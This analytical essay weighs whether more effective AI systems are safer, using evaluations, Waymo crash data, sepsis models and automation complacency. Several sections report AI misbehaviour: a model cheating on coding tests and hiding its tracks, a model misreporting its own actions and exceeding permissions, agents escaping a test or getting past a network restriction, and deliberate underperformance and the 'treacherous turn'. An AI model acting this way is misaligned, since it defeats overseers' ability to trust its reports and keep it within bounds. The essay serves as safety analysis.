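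A test measures how well a system performed in that test. To argue that the system is too weak to be dangerous, we need to know that the best performance anyone could get from it is below the level at which the task becomes dangerous. That best performance may be much higher than the test result. Ordinary measurements of effectiveness are even less suitable, because they tend to average over users instead of taking the best. When Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed 16 programmers down, they learned little about what the most skilful user with the best tools could do.

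Elicitation is the attempt to bring a model's measured performance up to its actual capability by finding the prompts, tools and training that get the most out of it. Nobody can show that elicitation is complete, because someone may later find a better set-up. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

A recent test of a harmless skill shows how much the set-up can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. Solving a game in fewer moves earns a higher score. Software called a harness shows the model the state of the game, passes its moves back and controls how much it remembers. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that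 the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, but the gap is there at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

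The main difference between the harnesses is memory. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the conversation when it grew long. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points.

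OpenAI had seen the same thing in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same thing.

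Both of Astra's scores are correct, and ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which compares models from different companies on equal terms. But if the games had tested a skill that became dangerous at a score of 80%, the Standard result would have suggested a safety margin of 17 points, and the adapter would have eliminated that margin without any change to the model. Attackers don't have to use the Standard harness. A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case better tools alone would not reveal what it could do.

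### Inability arguments have become harder to make

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers didn't intend. It argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it both had situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, explains that this kind of argument is attractive because developers don't have to devise a test for every kind of damage a misaligned model might do. It adds that developers will need another strategy once models can both hide their aims and cause harm.

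In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report on their review of the argument, which took about four person-months. They thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show expert stealth on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that mattered, that it lacked such stealth in actual use, because the tests covered a narrow range of situations and DeepMind hadn't specified what tools or memory the model would have. This is again the gap between the two sides of the inequality. The reviewers judged the argument by the standard they would expect for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or only as research.

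Anthropic had trouble with the argument at about the same time. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled out the need for these safeguards with every earlier model. It could no longer do so with Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 remained below a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out with confidence that the model had reached the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

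A margin of safety can also disappear quickly. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its models' score on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could find security flaws and build parts of an attack in OpenAI's tests but could not complete an attack alone, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). Little more than two months later, OpenAI could no longer say that its newest model was unable to complete an attack alone.

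### Why developers set thresholds on dangerous capabilities

Developers need a way to decide when they can no longer justify releasing a model by its inability to cause harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for this in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. OpenAI chose areas where it could describe a plausible route to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also required that tests could track the danger, and that the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

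Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general instruction. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

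General usefulness would be a poor substitute for these levels because it covers many tasks, most of them harmless. A model could become much more useful by translating better without becoming more dangerous. Usefulness also depends on what customers are allowed to do with the model. OpenAI limits who can use Astra's most advanced hacking skills, so an ordinary customer may find Astra as useless for breaking into a server as a model that knows nothing about servers. OpenAI therefore runs its capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, using the best tools OpenAI has.

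The thresholds are partly based on effectiveness. A model reaches the High level for AI research if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This is Johnston's comparison with the user, the task and the year specified. It is relevant to safety because OpenAI has reason to worry about this task.

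On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the model's training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it took over a computer with a well-protected browser, which only had to open a file.

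OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, then released it, saying its safeguards were now sufficient. Astra was no longer too weak to cause serious harm, so OpenAI was relying on those safeguards and on the model's own dispositions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had argued that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that safeguards work. This omission matters much more once a model is capable of serious harm. In August, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

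### What a model can do and what it will do

A threshold of this kind measures a model's capabilities, but harm depends on how the model behaves. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra, the more capable hacker, never did. Judged by capability alone, Astra is the more dangerous model, even though it behaved better in these tests.

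A model's lack of harmful intentions does little to prevent misuse, because the user supplies the intention and the model needs only the skill. A model that never attacks anything on its own initiative may still carry out an attack for a thief who gets past its refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, leaving 8.5% for other safeguards to catch.

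The objection is stronger for unintended behaviour, but good behaviour is hard to establish. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model may meet conditions in use that its testers never created, and that a very rare input may trigger a disastrous response. A model that lacks the necessary skill is safe in those cases too. If a model has the skill, developers have to rely on evidence about its behaviour, even though that evidence has gaps. OpenAI's framework accepts such evidence as part of the case for a model above a threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, now required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, and was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

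Crossing a threshold is therefore a reason to look for other protection, but it does not prove that a model will do harm, and may not even prove that it could. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's point that failing a test of a dangerous skill suggests a model is safe in that respect, while passing is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous, because answering exam questions about a weapon is easier than helping someone build one.

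Some disasters don't require dangerous skills like stealth or hacking. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. An AI system that could never break into those computers might still write such an update, and the worse it was at programming, the more likely that would be.

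## When does an AI system that works better cause less harm?

Better programming would have made the CrowdStrike outage less likely, because the harm came from doing a task badly. Harm from failure gives the clearest reason to expect an effective system to be safer than an ineffective one. This reasoning holds only if doing the task well includes avoiding the harm and somebody depends on the result.

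A delivery robot that saves time by driving through red lights doesn't meet the first condition, because it delivers more parcels an hour but also hits more people. A car that won't start doesn't meet the second, because it is useless but harmless unless someone was relying on it to reach a hospital.

When both conditions hold, the expected harm from one task is

$$H = q \times u \times L$$

Here q is the probability that the system fails, u is the probability that nobody makes up for the failure in time, and L is the loss that follows. Suppose an alarm misses 40% of dangerous infections, and doctors overlook half of the missed cases until it is too late. Then 20% of infected patients go without timely treatment. An alarm that misses only 20% of infections halves that figure, provided the doctors stay as watchful as before. (Total harm also depends on how often people use the system.)

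### Driving

Driving meets both conditions, since arriving without hitting anyone is part of the job and everyone on the road depends on it. Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities and regularly compares their crashes with those of human drivers. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 841 fewer crashes. It estimates a 95% reduction in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, from 58 to about 3.

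The reductions varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 404. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below the expected number, probably because a careful driver can't stop other people from running into the back of their car.

Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods from its own peer-reviewed papers, and publishes the data so others can check the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, did an independent check. The comparison was difficult mainly because companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person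 would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes without a human driver, 68% fewer per mile than people had.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes with injuries | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer injury crashes | 35% fewer police-reportable crashes |
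| Crashes with cyclists | 86% fewer, injury crashes only | 19% more, from only 3 crashes |

The San Francisco result comes from IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which also reports a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The two San Francisco figures count different kinds of crash. They also compare Waymo with different groups of human drivers. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Busy streets have more crashes, so Waymo's adjustment may account for some of the gap. The cyclist figure from Teoh and colleagues is too uncertain to show an increase, since its confidence interval runs from 62% fewer crashes to 269% more.

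Both analyses leave out freeways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. Waymo's cars have also not driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) mentions one death in the federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

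The comparison with human drivers favors Waymo in two ways. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human crash rate also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that having a lower rate does not make a car "safe". But two teams using different methods found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, which is strong evidence that these cars do less harm than the average driver on these streets. It is weaker evidence that improving a system makes it safer, because neither team compared the cars with a worse version of the same system.

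### Predicting sepsis

Hospitals have used two versions of the same AI system to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a model that scores every patient's risk from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, an independent test of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Epic's model got 0.63, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. With the alert threshold set at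 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

Wong and colleagues also found that the model caught 183 patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, or 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. This count comes closest to measuring effectiveness, since it compares the model with what doctors were already doing.

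Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from its own studies, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined tests at other hospitals, covering 922,754 cases, and got 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

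Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that each hospital can tune to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the old version flagged 6 to 13 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, and the new version flagged 3 to 7.

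In the formula above, the new version lowers q. But Wong and colleagues measured predictions and did not test whether fewer patients died. Alarms can also affect u, because nurses who have answered many false ones may be slower to answer the next. If staff responded to every alert from the new version, they would check 24 to 69 alerts for each one that came within four hours before sepsis. The researchers suggest silencing repeat alerts.

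The comparison also leaves out some of the patients who needed help soonest. Epic advises against using the new model's scores in the first hour if a blood count isn't available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. They made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the hospital. Better performance on the remaining cases probably reduces harm, but how much depends on what staff do with the alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

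### Harm to people who never chose the system

A model that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases is ineffective and may be unsafe, although it pursues no goal of its own. It is a different and much more common kind of counterexample than Johnston's single-goal system.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) collected cases of this sort in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They argue that critics, companies and regulators tend to assume that AI systems work as advertised, and so go straight to debating whether using them is ethical. Many systems don't work. Some attempt an impossible task, such as reading a person's character from their face. Others have faults in their design, break down in conditions their developers didn't expect, or never had the abilities the seller claimed.

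Michigan used software to detect unemployment benefit fraud and wrongly accused claimants in more than 20,000 cases, often without an official checking the software's result. One man went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a thief. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a similar case in the Netherlands, where the authorities used a risk classification system in a programme that wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars.

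These people were not the systems' operators, which helps to answer the objection that nobody would keep a useless system. An agency that wants to process fraud cases cheaply may be satisfied with software that does so but gets them wrong. The software saves the agency work, and most of the harm falls on people who can't switch it off. Whether the software counts as effective depends on whether its task is to close cases or to find fraud.

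Raji and colleagues want regulators to make developers show that a system works before discussing its subtler ethical problems. This would catch many failures, but the software was only partly to blame in these cases. A false accusation does much less damage if an official checks the evidence before stopping someone's benefits. Even with the same poor predictions, the Dutch authorities could have protected many families by giving them a proper way to contest the accusations.

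### Why a useless medicine can be unsafe

American drug law has dealt with the same question for decades. A 1938 act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe, Congress also required companies to provide substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that a drug had the effect they claimed.

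The two requirements, safety and effectiveness, can't always be judged separately, even though a sugar pill is safe and doesn't work. The Supreme Court explained why in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979). Cancer patients had sued for access to Laetrile, a substance made from apricot kernels, which the government had not approved. A lower court sided with them, reasoning that safety and effectiveness meant nothing for people who were going to die anyway.

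The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a drug is unsafe for anyone if its potential to injure or kill is not offset by a possible benefit. Doctors often can't tell in advance which patients are beyond help, and a patient who takes a useless drug instead of an effective one may lose the chance of a cure. The Court noted that even before 1962, officials had considered effectiveness when they judged the safety of drugs for fatal diseases.

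An ineffective treatment can harm patients by leading them to give up care that works. A useless cold remedy does little harm this way, because colds get better without treatment. By the same reasoning, a sepsis model that misses most cases does little harm if nurses keep watching their patients as closely as before, but a great deal if the hospital cuts back on nurses because it has the model.

The parallel with drugs works best for AI systems with a single job. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and companies can run trials for each. A general-purpose chatbot may give medical advice, write contracts and repair software, and nobody could run a controlled trial of every use. Proof that it works for one use is little help in predicting the harm if it fails in another.

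### Reliable parts and safe wholes

Even for a single task, engineers distinguish safety from reliability, which is how consistently a part does what its designers specified. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief signal, as engineers expected. The software probably treated this signal as a landing and turned off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications. More reliable parts would not have helped, because the fault lay in how the parts worked together.

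Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies Leveson's work to AI and argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. He points out that accurate facial recognition can help a malicious government persecute people more efficiently. More accurate software would have protected Robert Williams, but it would also put dissidents at greater risk. The harm to dissidents is misuse, and it arises because the software does its task well.

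Dobbe uses weather forecasts in aviation to show that reliability isn't necessary for safety. AI models sometimes get the weather wrong, but crews update the forecasts with live measurements, and pilots train for sudden changes. Forecasting errors may cost airlines money, but they seldom endanger a flight. The rest of the system keeps u low even when q is fairly high.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend treating every AI component as an untrusted box and placing independent checks around it, so that no single failure can cause an accident. Suppose an AI system overlooks 1 obstacle in 100, and a separate sensor also overlooks 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only 1 time in 10,000. If both tend to fail in fog, the sensor adds much less protection. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the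 checker to work differently from the system it checks.

*Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) also argues that engineers can often show that a system is safe without showing that the AI inside it is. This approach is harder to apply to chatbots and AI agents. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that for much office work, nobody can specify a correct answer in advance, so a checker has nothing to compare the output against. The checker would probably need AI too, and might then make the same mistakes.

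An effectiveness figure can therefore be used to infer safety only if it covers the whole system in use, including the people and the checks. A benchmark score for the AI component alone may lead someone to overestimate or underestimate the system's safety.

### Good tools can weaken their users

People are often the last check on an AI system, and they tend to pay less attention when they seldom have to intervene. In 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, steering itself on Autopilot, drove into a lorry crossing the road. According to Dobbe, American accident investigators found that the system couldn't recognise a crossing lorry, and that its design let the driver rely on it too much and stop attending to the road for long periods. IIHS describes the same problem in today's partly automated cars, where supervising is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much.

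Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people catch an automatic system's failures in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while the system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant throughout the session, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They caught nearly all of them when watching for faults was their only job, so they seem to have missed failures because they turned their attention to other tasks.

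A better system can therefore lead to more accidents. Suppose a system makes 10 dangerous errors in 1,000 tasks, and an alert supervisor catches 8, leaving 2. An improved version makes 5, but the supervisor has relaxed and catches only 2, leaving 3. In the formula, q has halved but u has tripled. Waymo's cars avoid this problem because nobody in the car is supposed to be supervising. The danger is probably greatest when a system works well enough for people to trust it but still needs supervision.

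Users may also lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

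The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the decline. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two kinds of examination, so the groups may have differed. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have become less attentive when no software was helping.

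If the decline is real, it affects how we should measure effectiveness. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That is about 3 percentage points higher than the same doctors' rate without it in the same months, which suggests that the AI helps, but about 3 points lower than their rate before it was introduced. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so the drop from the earlier rate may owe more to changes in patients or workload than to the AI. Even so, a system can score well on Johnston's definition of effectiveness partly by making people worse at working without it.

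## Does high effectiveness show that a system is under control?

Unintended behaviour is a different problem from poor performance, because a system that pursues the wrong goal may be very good at it. But there is a reason to expect less unintended behaviour from effective systems. A system that never follows instructions helps almost nobody, so one that helps people a lot must follow them at least some of the time.

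The multiplication that split effectiveness into capability and controllability makes this more exact. Write c for how often a system achieves the goal it is pursuing, k for how often that goal is the operator's, and e for how often the operator succeeds. On the same assumptions as before,

$$e = c \times k$$

Since c can't be more than 1, k must be at least as large as e. An operator who succeeds in 72% of attempts can conclude, without knowing anything about how the system was built, that it pursued the right goal in at least 72% of them. If the success rate is 99%, the system pursued something else at most 1% of the time.

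Better control also has two benefits at once. The table shows a system that achieves its goal in 90% of attempts and has the operator's goal in 80% of them, then shows what happens when each figure is improved separately.

| | c | k | Operator succeeds | System achieves an unwanted goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90% | 80% | 72% | 18% |
| Better control | 90% | 90% | 81% | 9% |
| More capability | 100% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

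Better control makes the operator more successful and halves the rate at which the system achieves something unwanted. If developers mostly improve their systems this way, usefulness and safety will rise together because control causes both. More capability helps the operator almost as much, but it also makes the system better at achieving goals that nobody gave it. The success rate alone still doesn't show whether control or capability has improved.

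### A cheat can look like a success

The operator also has to recognise a success, which can be hard. METR had this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra.

METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours would mean that the model has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person two hours. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

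Sol often cheated. It exploited bugs in the test software, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to cover its tracks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes. Its cheating rate was the highest on record for any publicly tested model. METR (2026) got very different estimates depending on how it scored these attempts:

| What METR did with cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
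|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

How cheating is scored can change the estimate of a model's time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on four and failing two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the cheating attempts are discarded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Because the horizon is set at a 50% success rate, these tasks are longer than the model's horizon under the first method and shorter under the other two. Discarding the cheating attempts also leaves only six, which makes the estimate less certain. METR lost all its data for several of its most informative long tasks by discarding such attempts.

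The lowest estimate comes closest to effectiveness. Someone who wants working software gains little from a program that passes its tests only because the model found the answers. (It is still not a measure of effectiveness in Johnston's sense, since METR did not compare people working with and without the model.)

The highest estimate comes closer to measuring capability, because it counts how often the model passed, which was apparently its aim. But the capability it measures is narrow. A model that finds the hidden answer to a 20-hour task has shown that it can find hidden answers, and it may be unable to do 20 hours of work without cheating. The lowest estimate, by contrast, may understate what the model can do, because Sol could perhaps have solved some of the tasks on which it cheated.

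METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and the first two confidence intervals overlap, so we can't subtract 11.3 from 270 and attribute the difference to poor control. But the spread does show that a measurement of a model's usefulness can depend heavily on whether anyone looked for unwanted behaviour and how they scored it.

METR looked for cheating, but a busy customer may check only that the program passes its tests, and so will count cheating as success. The rule that k is at least as large as e then no longer holds, because e includes attempts in which the model pursued the wrong goal. A model that cheats more will seem more effective to this customer, and may therefore seem to be under better control.

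### Do buyers reward control?

The market version of the argument starts with customers, who have good reason to look more carefully because they are paying for the work. Companies want systems they can rely on, so a developer whose systems ignore instructions will lose business to one whose systems follow them. If this is right, most systems in wide use will be well controlled.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to make business sense, though they also wanted regulation to strengthen companies' control over it.

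In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, which seems to bear them out. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

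GPT-6.1 Astra was better at complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. OpenAI could have sold this more capable model but held it back because it didn't stay within its limits. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

The case supports the market argument less than it first appears to. OpenAI's own researchers found the problem before any customer could. The decision also came in a month when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development, so OpenAI had reasons other than sales to be careful. Customers can punish a developer only for faults they notice, and it is hard to notice when a model misreports its own actions. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2, it advertised a kind of control that customers can see, namely slides, documents and spreadsheets that follow the user's directions more closely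 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

Buyers may also want persistence, which can conflict with control. GPT-6.1 Astra showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. The model should work around some obstacles, such as a missing file, but stop at others, such as a password it doesn't have.

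Control includes understanding what the user wants, which makes a system more useful. It also includes stopping at the limits of the system's permission, which can make it less useful, at least until something goes wrong. Suppose a cautious model finishes 85 of every 100 tasks and never exceeds its permission, while a persistent model finishes 95 and exceeds its permission in one of them. A customer who counts finished tasks will prefer the persistent model.

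### How much does a clean record prove?

In "Half baked ideas", Johnston pointed out another gap in the argument: a system could usually be controllable and still fail catastrophically often enough that at least one such failure was very likely.

A system that almost always obeys can still fail severely. Suppose it does a million tasks a day and obeys in 99.99% of them. It then disobeys 100 times a day. Most of these failures may be trivial, but if one in 10,000 is severe, a severe failure will happen about every 100 days.

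A single customer would see almost none of this. A company that gave the system 5,000 tasks a year would have about a 61% chance of seeing no failures that year. Its managers would reasonably think the system was under control and have no reason to pay more for a better one. This is another limit on the market argument, because the harm may be serious in total but too rare for most buyers to notice.

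Testing on a larger scale helps, but less than we might hope. Suppose testers give a system 10,000 tasks and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}$$

This probability drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, a rate just under this limit would still mean almost 300 failures a day. To get the limit down to one failure a day, the testers would need about 3 million tasks without a failure. (A handy approximation is that n clean tasks put the limit at 3/n.)

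Even this calculation is valid only if the system's failures are independent and its later tasks resemble those in the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether models exceed their authority when a task is very hard or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, unlike Sol, again stayed within its limits every time. Capability and control had improved together, judging by this evaluation.

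The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got a different result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The attacks were simulated and affected no real systems. The two results don't conflict, because the tests put the models in different situations. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's perfect score might have expected Astra to do at least as well as Sol in the institute's test.

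A rare failure does less damage if somebody stops it quickly. OpenAI was training an agent that was meant to have no internet access. On 20 September, the agent got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system worked and raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later, and a fast system can do a lot in that time.

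### Could people learn the wrong lesson from good results?

Conditions may also change because the systems become more capable. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a future in which AI systems drive vehicles and control robots and weapons. At first, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators find that the systems made errors of judgement, so engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. After years of this, people conclude that smarter AI systems are safer.

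In Bostrom's story, people draw a natural conclusion from good data. Waymo's crash figures are real data of a similar kind. Bostrom worries that the relationship between effectiveness and safety could reverse at some point. A system with an unwanted goal might cooperate while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and stop cooperating once it is strong enough to resist them. He calls this a "treacherous turn".

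A clean record can't rule this out. Suppose we think there is a 1 in 100 chance that a system is biding its time in this way, behaving well because it is weak. If it would behave perfectly in 10,000 tasks whether or not it is biding its time, then seeing it do so should leave our estimate at 1 in 100. The record is still good evidence that the system rarely fails at random.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses a model called Claude Mythos Preview, accepts that a model might decide that being caught would be too damaging, and so do nothing suspicious for many months after release. Good behaviour in important work would then not be enough to show that the model is under control.

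Anthropic believes that earlier, weaker models lacked the skill to hide a harmful goal across such heavy use, so some of them would have revealed one. It has seen no sign of this. Because it builds each new model in much the same way as the last, it therefore thinks the next one is unlikely to have such a goal either. This is a reasonable answer to Bostrom. It is also consistent with Hägele and colleagues' finding that models' errors become more erratic over long tasks, which would make a long, faultless deception difficult. But the argument works best when each model is only slightly more capable than the one before. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than between earlier releases.

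### Why a better-controlled system may be more dangerous

The danger can grow even without deception. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as the best-aligned (roughly, behaving as its developers intend) that the company had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure. Yet Anthropic thought Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

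Anthropic explains this by comparing two mountain guides. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because experienced guides are hired for harder climbs and their skill takes clients to the most dangerous parts of the mountain.

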